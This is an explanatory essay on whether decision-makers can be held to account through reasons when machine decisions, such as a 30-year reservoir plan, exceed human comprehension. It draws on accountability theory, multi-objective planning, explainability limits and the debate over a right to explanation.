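# Reason-giving and accountability when machine decisions exceed human comprehension

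## What does it mean to hold a decision-maker to account through reasons?

One party is accountable to another when it must explain and justify its conduct to the other, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Ministers are accountable in this way to parliaments, doctors to medical boards, and planning offices to the people whose building plans they refuse. Much of this process depends on reasons. The decision-maker explains why it acted as it did, someone checks whether the reasons are true and good enough, and what happens next depends on the result.

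Public bodies and companies now use computer systems that learn their own rules from data to make some of their decisions or advise on them. Such a system may weigh a great many considerations at once in a decision whose consequences last for years or decades, such as how to plan a region's flood defences for the next fifty years. Even if the system chooses well, nobody may be able to follow why it chose as it did, and it is then unclear what a demand for reasons could achieve.

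The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping, and in medieval England it was at first subjects who gave accounts to their ruler. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to report what they owned, and royal agents recorded the results in the Domesday Books. The Magna Carta of 1215 was meant to make the king answerable as well. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, interprets its Clause 61 as making the king answer to a body of twenty-five elected barons. Any four of them could bring him a grievance and claim redress, backed by the threat of military force.

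### The actor, the forum and the three stages

In politics, "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the public administration scholar Mark Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an institutional arrangement that lets one party call another to account. The question about machine decisions concerns this second sense.

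The standard definition of accountability as a mechanism comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is the person or body entitled to ask for reasons and to judge them, such as a superior, a journalist, a court or an audit office. It need not be the actor's employer or have given the actor its powers, and courts usually have not. First, the actor informs the forum about its conduct, often explaining and justifying it. The forum then questions the actor and may challenge the information or the legitimacy of the conduct. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Writers on AI still start from this definition, as *Follow the Norm* (2026) does.

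The definition excludes much of what is treated as accountability. Propaganda does not count, nor does an account that the actor was free to withhold. Transparency is not enough either, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. A town that posted the complete code of its planning software online would be transparent, but that alone would not make it accountable to anyone.

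Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include sanctions. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of a sanction, whether or not anyone imposes it, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" because many ombudsmen obtain redress for people without being able to punish anyone. Kun states more bluntly that accountability cannot exist without sanctions.

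### What reasons do in a refused building permit

Suppose a homeowner applies to add a second storey and the town's planning office refuses. If the office sends her only the word "refused", she can resent the outcome or try again at random, and a review board has little to examine. If the office instead explains that the house would be 9.4 metres high, above the 9-metre limit, and would shade the neighbour's garden for most of the winter, the refusal rests on claims that other people can check. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, which divides the accountability process much as Bovens does, calls the duty to explain and justify a decision a reason-giving requirement.

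When the questioning starts, the homeowner can challenge each reason. She can measure the height again. She can ask how the office calculated the shade, and point out that the house across the road is taller and has a permit. Or she can accept every fact and argue that housing an elderly parent justifies some winter shade. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020), which applies Bovens's scheme to algorithms in public bodies, distinguishes accountability from mere disclosure by the forum's ability to probe the logic of a decision. On this account, questioning matters most where standards are still unsettled, as they tend to be around new technology, because the parties find out what is acceptable partly by arguing over it.

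The board can also use the reasons to decide what to do once it has reached a view. A wrong measurement calls for a new measurement and perhaps a permit. Unequal treatment of similar houses calls for a clearer rule. If an official made up the shade problem to please a friend, the official should be disciplined. If the reasons hold, the refusal stands and the homeowner knows what to change in her next design. Without reasons, the board could still overturn the refusal, but it would struggle to say what had gone wrong or to prevent it from happening again. That is a serious loss if, as Kun argues, the purpose of judging past conduct is to steer future conduct.

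### Reasons that favour a decision and reasons that produced it

The invented shade problem shows that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is the consideration the decision-maker acted on. The two often coincide, but a decision-maker can fail to act on a consideration that favours an act, or can act on one that does not favour it.

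The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. But the minister is corrupt, and her motivating reason is instead that the tax will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which a man who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease gives blood so that the transfusion service will test him. His motivating reason is intelligible, but on balance he lacked a good normative reason, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

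A related distinction is between explanation, an account of why a decision came out as it did, and justification, an account of why it was right or permissible. Motivating reasons often supply the explanation, though not always in a simple way. Othello kills Desdemona because of an infidelity that never took place. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the killing is explained by the fact that he believed she was unfaithful. An explanation can also include things that were nobody's reason, such as a clerk's fatigue or a default setting in a program.

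The planning office can therefore have an explanation for a decision without a justification, or the reverse. Suppose it refused the permit because it relied on an old map that put the property line two metres too far east. The mistake explains the refusal, but nothing justifies it. Now suppose that software recommended refusal, that nobody can reconstruct how it reached that recommendation, and that engineers later find the ground too soft to carry a second storey. The soft ground justifies the refusal, but nobody knows whether it had anything to do with the recommendation.

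Babic and colleagues think this second situation can be good enough. They compare it to an appeal in the American federal courts, where the higher court reviews the quality of the reasons in the trial judge's opinion, not the judge's private motives. They think a patient placed low in the queue for a kidney is entitled to a justification of that place based on medical need, likely success and the exclusion of factors such as race. A description of how the software works internally would not give the patient what matters. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if no one can explain it.

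This is persuasive when people care mainly about the outcome. It is weaker when the forum is looking for corruption or prejudice, since a decision made from a bad motive can still have a sound justification, as the sugar tax shows. It also generalises poorly from one case to the next. The engineers' finding vindicates one refusal, but the homeowner's neighbours, whose soil is firm, can learn very little from it about how the software will treat them. The reliability requirement is meant to fill that gap, but someone has to establish the reliability, which is difficult when the decisions are few and their results are slow to arrive.

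### Answerable before blameworthy

People can be asked for their reasons without being accused of anything. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, the philosopher Angela Smith (2012) treats a person as answerable for whatever they can sensibly be asked to justify. She is answerable for her actions and most of her attitudes, because they reflect her judgements about what counts in favour of what, but not for her height, because "Why are you so short?" could at most be a request for an explanation. Criticism also requires that the conduct broke a moral norm. A planning officer is therefore answerable for every refusal, including the correct ones.

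*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same order of events to people who set AI systems to work. They are liable to a demand for reasons when the system does harm, and if they can justify or excuse what they did, the presumptive route to blame closes. If they can do neither, it stays open. (Philosophers sometimes use "accountability" for a kind of moral responsibility tied to blame. Smith and David Shoemaker disagree about whether that is anything over and above answerability, but Bovens's relation between actor and forum can hold whichever of them is right.)

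Opaque tools strain this order because a decision-maker can give honest reasons that don't adequately explain the decision. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a public official who ranks job applicants with rating software. When asked for her reasons, she truthfully says that she had little time and that the software seemed the fairest and most accurate method available to her. But her employer trained her badly, and the software is unreliable for the post in question. No reasonable questioner should be satisfied with her reasons. Loi and Spielkamp add that blaming her would not produce accountability either, since the rejected applicants would still lack an adequate account of why they lost. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification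 of Explainability*, finds the same failure in a judge who cannot say why a program recommended a longer prison term. The judge does not fully know what she is doing, and she also fails the prisoner, who can rightfully demand an answer from her. Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can give such answers; whether a machine could is a separate dispute.

### Three sources of opacity

A decision process is opaque when people cannot see into it or cannot understand it. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity, which call for quite different remedies.

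Deliberate secrecy is one obstacle to holding a decision-maker to account. American courts have used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will offend again, and its maker has kept the method secret. Busuioc recounts that journalists at ProPublica found what they took to be racial bias only by comparing the program's scores with what defendants later did. A court or legislature can end this kind of secrecy by ordering disclosure.

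The reader may also lack the training to understand what is disclosed. A judge who received the full source code of a risk-scoring program would probably learn nothing from it. An expert witness or a better education would solve this problem.

The remaining source is complexity that persists after full disclosure to an expert reader. Busuioc describes how it arises in neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple units. The network derives its own features from the data, which may not match anything a person would recognise, and combines them using millions of numerical weights. Even where every feature has a plain meaning, hundreds or thousands of them may interact in a single result. An engineer could inspect each weight and still not understand why the network produced that result. This complexity makes a machine decision exceed human comprehension in the strict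 sense, because neither a court order nor a better-trained reader can remove it.

People sometimes accept such complexity unnecessarily. COMPAS uses 137 features, but researchers cited by Busuioc matched its performance with models that use two or three. A forum should then ask why anyone bought the complicated program. The hard cases are those where any rule simple enough to follow would perform much worse.

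### The problem as an argument

For those cases the difficulty fits into three lines.

1. To hold a decision-maker to account through reasons, a forum must be able to assess the reasons.
2. For some machine decisions, no human forum can assess the reasons.
3. So for those decisions either accountability through reasons fails, or something other than the forum's own understanding must carry part of the load.

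The requirement that a forum be able to assess reasons can seem obvious, since a board cannot review a decision by approving a page of symbols it doesn't understand. Babic and colleagues challenge the requirement somewhat, because on their view the forum can ignore what went on inside the machine and assess only the considerations that favour the outcome. That may leave little enough for a forum to understand when the decision concerns a kidney queue, where perhaps half a dozen considerations are relevant. But the considerations for and against a fifty-year flood plan may be too many, and too entangled, for any board to weigh. How strict the requirement should be depends on whether people are owed reasons when machines decide about them, and on whether anyone can justify a decision to people who cannot follow the reasons for it.

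The claim that no human forum can assess some machine decisions is partly empirical. In support of it, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that when one of the most advanced AI systems makes a decision, its reasons exist, "if anywhere", in patterns of internal activity that humans cannot at present interpret. Researchers may learn to read more of those patterns. Loi and Spielkamp doubt that opaque models make accountability impossible or even raise a unique problem, since people have long delegated work to organisations in which it is hard to tell who decided what. Defenders of the claim therefore need to explain why many tradeoffs and long time spans should defeat human understanding in particular. The claim would be much weaker if a simplified explanation could tell a forum what it needs to know without misleading it. It would be stronger if the reasons a machine states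 turned out not to be the ones it acted on, because a forum could then understand the stated reasons without having assessed the real ones.

Medicine offers a partial precedent for trusting decisions without a full explanation. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades although nobody fully understands how it works, and Babic and colleagues attribute the public's trust in such drugs to clinical trials and the belief that regulators care about safety. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* expresses hope for something similar in government, supported by a new kind of official record and technical auditing. Other machines might do some of the questioning, and courts and legislatures will have to decide what reasons to require for decisions this complex. The precedent is weakest for decisions whose results take a long time to appear. Patients can tell within hours whether a painkiller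 has worked, and regulators can repeat the trial. A flood plan may not be tested until the people who approved it have retired or died, which leaves open who could answer for it then.

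## Why do many tradeoffs and long time spans defeat human understanding?

A plan for a river involves more considerations than a kidney waiting list does, and each choice changes what later choices can achieve. An invented example lets us count what a person would have to follow.

Suppose a region puts a machine in charge of a dam. At the start of every month for 30 years, the machine sets the water release to high or low. It has 12 objectives: electricity, irrigation, drinking water, flood safety downstream, flood safety on the lakeshore, fish, wetlands, boat traffic, recreation, water quality, low wear on the dam, and fairness between the towns above and below it. A high release in April generates electricity and helps the boats, but it may leave too little water for the farms in August.

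Engineers already study such problems. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models four dams on the Nile, with the amount of water each releases set every month for 20 years. The four objectives were to limit farm water shortages in Egypt, limit them in Sudan, keep the Aswan reservoir high enough to generate power, and produce electricity in Ethiopia. The best method tested found an average of 327 policies, each balancing these objectives differently. The calculation could not settle the three countries' dispute over the river, because it does not determine how much Egyptian irrigation an extra unit of Ethiopian electricity is worth.

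### Twelve totals and one score

A policy is a rule that says what to do in every situation that may arise, for example "in March, release high if the lake is more than three-quarters full". Nobody knows the weather in advance, so one policy can lead to many different 30-year runs. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain how to evaluate a policy under several objectives. For each objective, they add up its scores over time and average the result over the possible runs. For objective number i in the reservoir example, this gives

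Vᵢ = E[rᵢ(1) + γ·rᵢ(2) + γ²·rᵢ(3) + … + γ³⁵⁹·rᵢ(360)]

Here rᵢ(1) is the objective's score in the first month, E is the average over possible runs, and γ is a discount factor, which makes later months count for less when it is below 1. If γ is 0.995, the last month counts about a sixth as much as the first. The planning horizon, or how far ahead consequences count in a decision, therefore depends partly on the value somebody chose for γ.

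Each policy ends up with twelve totals. If one policy does at least as well as another on all twelve and better on one, it is plainly preferable. Usually each does better on some objectives, and then the totals alone do not rank them. The common remedy is to give each objective a weight and add everything up:

U = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₂V₁₂

The machine then follows the policy with the highest U. Hayes and colleagues object that this single score explains very little. They imagine a robot that breaks a vase. If its owner asks why it did not swerve, a system with one score can report only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. A system that tracked each objective separately could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the risk of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute the estimate, or reply that a slight risk of hitting the dog was worth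 taking.

Even with separate totals, the owner or the region must still judge the exchange rates between them. If a unit of fish has twice the weight of a unit of electricity, the machine will give up as much as two units of electricity for one of fish. Twelve objectives have 66 exchange rates, one for each pair. If the weights are fixed, a board needs only the 11 rates between electricity and each of the other objectives to work out the rest. For example, if a unit of fish is worth two of electricity, and a unit of electricity is worth three of irrigation, then a unit of fish is worth six of irrigation.

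Eleven numbers are manageable, but fixed weights often misrepresent what people care about. Water for crops matters more in a drought, and few towns would give up the last of their drinking water at the rate they accept when the lake is full. If the rates differ by season and by whether the lake is low, middling or full, there are 12 sets of circumstances and 132 independent rates. If they also vary with crop prices, recent floods and who lost out last year, there could soon be thousands. Even then, the board could not predict what the machine will do from the rates alone, because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, doubling the reward for electricity need not double the electricity produced.

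Time adds another difficulty when the objectives discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) proved that no fixed set of weights can then meet a few modest requirements, one of which is that today's preferences about tomorrow's choice still hold tomorrow. In the paper's example of procrastination, a day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value with each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth. Over an endless future, constant play adds up to 1.00 and constant work to 3.00. One day of play followed by constant work gives 3.20, and two days of play followed by constant work give 3.18. The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the same plan is best again, so the person never works and ends up with the worst total.

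To stick to the plan, the person has to keep changing the weights. After one day, work must count 1.8 times as much relative to play as it did at the start, because work has kept 0.9 of its value and play has kept 0.5. After ten days it must count about 357 times as much. A machine that discounted electricity sales faster than wetlands would have to change its weights in a similar way, and a board could not judge a release in year 12 without knowing what had happened before it. The problem disappears if every objective has the same discount rate, but Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct rate to impose on all of them.

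### Why the number of plans proves little

Choosing between two options every month for 30 years allows 2³⁶⁰ possible plans, or about 10¹⁰⁸. Nobody could read them all, but the number of alternatives does not make the chosen plan hard to understand. Similarly, people easily read ten-letter words, although there are about 141 trillion possible strings of ten letters.

A long plan can have a short description if it follows a pattern. "Release high from May to August and low otherwise" fixes all 360 settings in nine words. A policy that responds to the level of the lake takes only a little more space. If the machine distinguishes ten levels and twelve months, the policy fits in a table with 120 entries. The policies in the Nile model respond to only five numbers: the storage in each of the four reservoirs and the month.

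Such a table would be short and easy to read because it would list only the machine's decisions, not the reasons for them. Suppose it prescribes a low release in March when the lake is half full. To check that entry, a board has to compare the consequences of a low release with those of a high one. Those consequences depend on what the machine will do in April, which depends on what it will do in May, and so on for the rest of the 30 years. Each comparison also has to cover twelve objectives and many possible sequences of wet and dry years.

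### Steps taken for the sake of later steps

Some steps make sense only because of what comes later. *Strategically Linked Decisions in Long-Term Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük and Doshi-Velez, 2025) illustrates this with a maze in which a key lies slightly off the direct route. Fetching the key wastes time unless the planner later uses it to open the door to a shortcut. If someone blocks the door in advance, a good planner no longer fetches the key.

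They turn this observation into a measure, the strategic link score between an earlier step and a later one:

score = (probability of the earlier step) − (probability of the earlier step when the later step is unavailable)

A score of 1 means that the planner takes the earlier step only because the later one is available. A score of 0 means that removing the later step does not change whether the planner takes the earlier one.

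Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. It is recast here as a reservoir, using their numbers. A low release fills a half-full lake by the following month, while a high release leaves it half full. Two planners each start with a half-full lake and act for two months, trying to get the highest total reward. Each planner must take the same action whenever a situation recurs.

| Situation and release | Reward for planner A | Reward for planner B |
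|---|---|---|
| Half full, high release | 1 | 1 |
| Half full, low release | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Full, high release | 1 | 1 |
| Full, low release | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Both planners choose a low release in each month. Planner A gets 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 and planner B gets 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, whereas either would have got 2 from two high releases.

Now suppose engineers rule out a low release from a full lake. If planner A starts with a low release, it gets only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so it switches to high releases and gets 2. Its probability of starting low falls from 1 to 0, so the link score is 1. Planner B still does best by starting low, because it gets 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, which is more than 2. Its probability of starting low stays at 1, so the link score is 0.

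Both planners made the same releases from the dam. Planner A started low for the sake of the second month, while planner B started low because a low release was better in the first month anyway. Even a complete record of behaviour is therefore not enough to determine the reasons for it. The reasons matter to a board that reviews decisions one at a time. If the board approves planner A's first step and vetoes its second, the region ends up with 1.5, less than the 2 it would have had by ignoring the planner. The same veto leaves planner B's region with 2.5.

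The point applies well beyond two-month reservoirs. Researchers who try to infer an agent's goals from its actions can't find a unique answer, because different sets of rewards can make the same policy the best one, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that this ambiguity is limited if the agent sometimes picks options that aren't the best, and picks them less often the worse they are. Its choice frequencies then determine its rewards except for a part that depends only on the situation. That part cancels out over time, so it never affects what the agent does. But the observer has to know how much the agent discounts future rewards and how its surroundings respond to its actions. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez also found that link scores inferred from behaviour grew more accurate as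 the behaviour became more varied. A machine that always takes its best option therefore gives observers little evidence about its goals.

Experiments can reveal more than observation. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez simulated drivers who could leave a main road for a highway at any of ten junctions, and then closed the main road after the last junction. If the drivers had cooperated perfectly, they would have switched at the first junction. But the largest change before the closure came at the ninth, where the share staying on the main road fell by 25 percentage points, so the traffic as a whole reacted only shortly before reaching the closure. A region could test its reservoir machine the same way in a simulator, by ruling out a release in year 9 and looking for changes in year 2.

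However, the test can miss either-or links. If the machine holds back water in year 2 so that it can either irrigate in year 6 or sell electricity in year 9, ruling out only one of those later steps may not change the year 2 decision, so the test wouldn't reveal the link. A run of 360 monthly decisions contains 64,620 pairs to test, while a search for either-or links would have to cover about 7.7 million sets of three. A computer could do that, but the board would still have to make sense of the links it found.

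### Choices that reasons do not settle

In other cases, there may be no decisive reason for choosing one option over another. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that seems wrong too.

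The same test applies to the reservoir. Suppose one policy saves 40 farms, another saves a salmon run, and the board finds after full study that neither is better. If the two policies were equal, a version of the first that saved 41 farms would be better than the second. The board may reasonably deny that one more farm would make the first policy better.

A weighted sum cannot represent this, because it always ranks one policy higher or gives an exact tie, and the smallest improvement to either policy breaks a tie. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, traces the problem to the fact that several sets of weights may be permissible, with none uniquely correct. Suppose the board would accept any weight on farming from 0.50 to 0.65, with the rest going to fish. The farm policy scores 9 for farming and 4 for fish, and the salmon policy scores 6 and 8. At a weight of 0.50, the salmon policy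 wins by 7.0 to 6.5. At 0.65, the farm policy wins by 7.25 to 6.7. If the farm policy's farming score rises to 9.2, the weightings still disagree, because at 0.50 the farm policy loses by 7.0 to 6.6. Wang suggests that a machine could run several permissible weightings and flag a choice as hard when they disagree, though nobody has shown that this would work in practice.

Not everyone accepts that incommensurability exists. Some philosophers think one option is always better or the two are equal, and that people fail to see which. Others blame the vagueness of words like "better". Still others, such as Ruth Chang, add a fourth relation, "on a par", to better, worse and equal. On the first view, the board has a motive to keep studying because it might find a decisive reason, but on Raz's view further study may be pointless.

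This affects what people can learn by asking for reasons. If the machine saves the salmon, the farmers may ask why it did so rather than save their farms. On Raz's account, there may be good reasons for saving the salmon but none for saving the salmon *rather than* the farms. Raz infers that reasons alone cannot completely explain such a choice, and that the will must explain the rest. Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, accepts that reasons often fail to single out one option but rejects the inference. If a woman says she is driving downtown for a haircut, she has given her reason. She may also be able to say why she didn't take the train, but Bridges denies that every such question must have an answer. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, also argues that a choice between options that cannot be compared can be justified.

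An honest answer to the farmers might then be that either policy was defensible and somebody had to choose. A report that the salmon policy scored 0.5 higher would conceal both this and who made the choice, because the weight on farming decided the matter and an engineer may have set it. Hayes and colleagues think engineers should not carry that responsibility when the decision is important. Long time spans increase the responsibility. A person facing a series of close calls can favour the farms one year and the fish the next. A machine with fixed weights tends to resolve similar close calls the same way for 30 years, so the farmers may lose nearly every one. Even if each loss is permissible, the pattern might be unfair, so it needs its own justification.

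### Are some decisions impossible to explain?

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI systems will make some decisions that no one can explain. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His example is a neural network that weighs a hundred facts about a loan applicant. A list of all the facts and weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. An explanation that mentioned only the two most important facts would be readable, but it would omit 98 others that contributed, and a decision based on those two alone might have gone the other way.

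His general argument comes from data compression. A long string of bits can record a decision together with the model and data behind it. A simpler explanation that loses nothing would be a shorter string from which one could recover the original. But there are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty string. For three bits, that is eight strings and seven shorter ones. Any method that shortened every string would therefore have to shorten two of them to the same string, so some decisions have no accurate explanation simpler than the full record.

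The counting argument is correct, and it even shows that fewer than one in a thousand strings can be shortened by more than ten bits. But nearly all possible strings look random, and a machine doesn't make its decisions at random. Rivers rise and fall with the seasons, and the decisions of a machine that manages them well will reflect that regularity, as the nine-word release rule does. The argument establishes that some possible decisions resist compression, but not that most actual decisions do or that any particular one does.

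In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that gives the same outputs. Any explanation significantly shorter than that program must disagree with the model on at least one input, though that input may be trivial. A network with billions of weights can still have a simple, exact explanation if its behaviour is equally simple. But if a model's yes-or-no answers are random, Rao's calculation implies that an explanation less than about a sixth as long as the full table of answers will almost certainly get at least a quarter of them wrong.

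Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to hold in a limited range of cases. "The lake was nearly full and forecasters expected a storm" may explain one high release even if no similar sentence explains 30 years of them. This is the best reply to Yampolskiy, since people usually ask about one decision, not the whole model. It works less well when strategic links are long. If a low release in March makes sense only because of dozens of later steps, explaining it requires describing much of the plan.

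The number of inputs also matters. One way to approximate a smoothly varying policy is to divide the range of each input into ten parts and record one answer for each combination. Five inputs require 100,000 answers, and twelve require a trillion. Rao shows that the required length can grow exponentially. This growth is a worst case, because a policy may hardly respond to most of its inputs.

Yampolskiy's standard of complete accuracy is also too high to separate machines from people. Yampolskiy himself accepts that human decisions fail it, and cites experiments in which patients with divided brains made up reasons for what they had done. Bridges calls the ideal of an absolutely complete explanation a mirage, because an explanation fills a particular gap in someone's understanding, not every conceivable gap. Ministers are held accountable even though their explanations are incomplete, so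 incompleteness alone does not rule out accountability. The loan example raises a better worry, that the omitted facts might have changed the outcome.

He adds that a machine could be limited to decisions it can explain, but that its decisions would then be worse. The loss in quality varies, and it was close to zero for the COMPAS risk scores, which far simpler models matched.

Yampolskiy also argues that some accurate explanations would be incomprehensible, meaning that no human could completely understand them. He regards an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct, such as a demonstration that a chess program's queen sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves. Some proofs are too long for anyone to take in. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* adds that people hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion.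 It also appeals to Gödel's theorem that some true statements about numbers have no proof. If decisions correspond to such statements and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. Yampolskiy concedes that this correspondence need not preserve the meaning of the decision.

The length of the calculation is a more serious obstacle to understanding than Gödel's theorem or the limits of memory. A team could check any one branch of the reservoir calculation but might never finish checking them all, and its members could confirm thousands of correct pieces without any of them understanding why the whole favours a low release this March. Gödel's theorem adds little because there are two options a month, 360 months and a finite list of lake levels and weather patterns, so a finite calculation can prove which policy has the highest weighted sum. Limited memory is a lesser obstacle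 because auditors can use paper and work with colleagues to check accounts that none of them could hold in mind.

Yampolskiy acknowledges that systems range from fully explainable, such as noughts and crosses, to wholly incomprehensible. A reservoir's place in that range depends less on the number of months than on how strongly the months affect one another. If the lake refills every spring whatever the machine does, the 30 years split into 30 nearly separate problems, and a competent engineer could follow each of them. If the lake takes a decade to refill, the years can't be separated this way because each year's decisions affect the years that follow.

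## Are people owed reasons when machines decide about them?

If nobody can follow a reservoir machine's reasons, the region could stop asking for them and judge the machine by the harvests, the floods and the fish. That would save a lot of trouble, but it would wrong anyone who has a claim to reasons. Philosophers have defended such a claim in two main ways. Some start from the person affected by the decision, such as a farmer who gets too little water and wants to protect her interests. Others start from the public, which has put someone in charge of the river and wants to know how they use that power.

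### The interest in speaking up for oneself

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) makes a much-discussed case that individuals have such a right. It opens with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which officials arrest Josef K. and later have him executed without ever telling him the charge. Because he does not know the rules, he could not have stayed out of trouble by obeying them, and he cannot defend himself. Vredenburgh sees something similar in Washington, D.C., which in 2009 set out to improve its schools and began rating teachers with a complicated, secret model. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

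Josef K. and the teachers lacked what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, a cluster of abilities. People need to be able to put their interests and values to those who make the rules (representation), adjust their conduct to the rules to reach their goals (agency), and get mistakes and unfairness corrected afterwards (accountability). These abilities support one another. For example, few people would spend years qualifying for a post if they had no way to challenge a mistaken rejection.

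Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on decision-makers' discretion. A limit counts as a right only if it protects something important from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and doesn't burden anyone too much. Vredenburgh's argument has four premises.

1. In hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, nearly everyone has a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy.
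2. Opaque decisions threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information do.
4. The cost of giving explanations is one that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.
5. So people in such institutions have a right to explanation.

The right applies only to hierarchies that people can't avoid. A chess club may choose its captain without giving reasons, since members can leave. But a farmer who relies on a river can't move her fields to another one, so she is owed reasons for decisions about her water.

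One obvious objection to the third premise is that evidence of wrongdoing might be enough on its own. In 2012 and 2013 an American, Kyle Behm, applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs, and every employer rejected him. None explained why, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that result alone. But Vredenburgh thinks most applicants in Behm's position would have done nothing, because a layperson who learns that a test or a credit score counted against her usually can't tell whether it should have. The applicant needs to know why someone thought it relevant. If an employer admits to using credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, she can reply that they are a poor sign of it.

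### Rules, reasons and free experts

Vredenburgh thinks people need to know the rule behind a decision, but in most cases not the decision-maker's motivating reasons. For representation and accountability, they also need the main normative reasons for having the rule or for applying it as the decision-maker did. These reasons are a partial justification, which need not convince every reasonable citizen. For agency, people also need to know what generally brings about the result that the rule rewards. A would-be borrower, for example, benefits more from learning what makes people likely to repay loans than from learning how a program calculated her score.

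Knowing the rule a system follows can be enough to let people correct its mistakes. The Australian government's automated system for detecting overpaid welfare benefits, later known as Robodebt, spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year's fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. The system credits her with $1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have claimed while earning. Vredenburgh points out that once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning anything more about how the system had handled their own files.

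The fourth premise faces a dilemma, because a simple explanation may be too crude to help anyone, while a detailed one may help only people who can afford an expert. Tailoring an explanation to each person would solve this, but it would be very expensive for the decision-maker. Vredenburgh would instead require only a high-level description of the rules and give people free experts and advocates, much as welfare offices once gave claimants a caseworker to telephone. Someone who deals with hundreds of claimants also notices patterns of unfairness that no single claimant could see.

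Some procedures are so complex that any high-level description will be somewhat inaccurate. For these, Vredenburgh makes the right to explanation depend on the stakes. If the stakes are low, the right does not apply. If they are high and the procedure distributes harms or things people are entitled to, the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. If they are high but the procedure distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation will do, because fair competition requires only that competitors be equally well informed. The surrounding society also matters. When banks use many different credit-scoring models, a person needs to know less about any one of them.

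The strictest class fits punishment and welfare better than it fits planning decisions such as a reservoir machine's, although the machine seems to qualify because it distributes both floods and water to which farms may be entitled. A farmer could not avoid a low release in August by obeying a rule. Her interest is in influencing the rules and getting errors corrected, and it might help her to learn that the machine cuts irrigation before drinking water in dry years, and why. Such a summary might not be accurate enough to rely on.

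### Is a general right necessary?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of automated decisions. They consider a right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that power needs a justification which all reasonable citizens could accept), and a right to a general account of a whole automated system. They conclude that such a right would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of securing what people want than some alternative. They also suspect that defenders of the right apply a double standard, demanding more justification for automated decisions than for comparable government policies based on social and natural science. A health ministry, for instance, may set a vaccination schedule using statistics that few parents could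 follow, and hardly anyone thinks each parent has a right to have them explained.

This challenges Vredenburgh's third premise, because explanations are unnecessary if audits or appeals would serve the same purpose. Karlan and Kugelberg grant that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support something as strong as a right.

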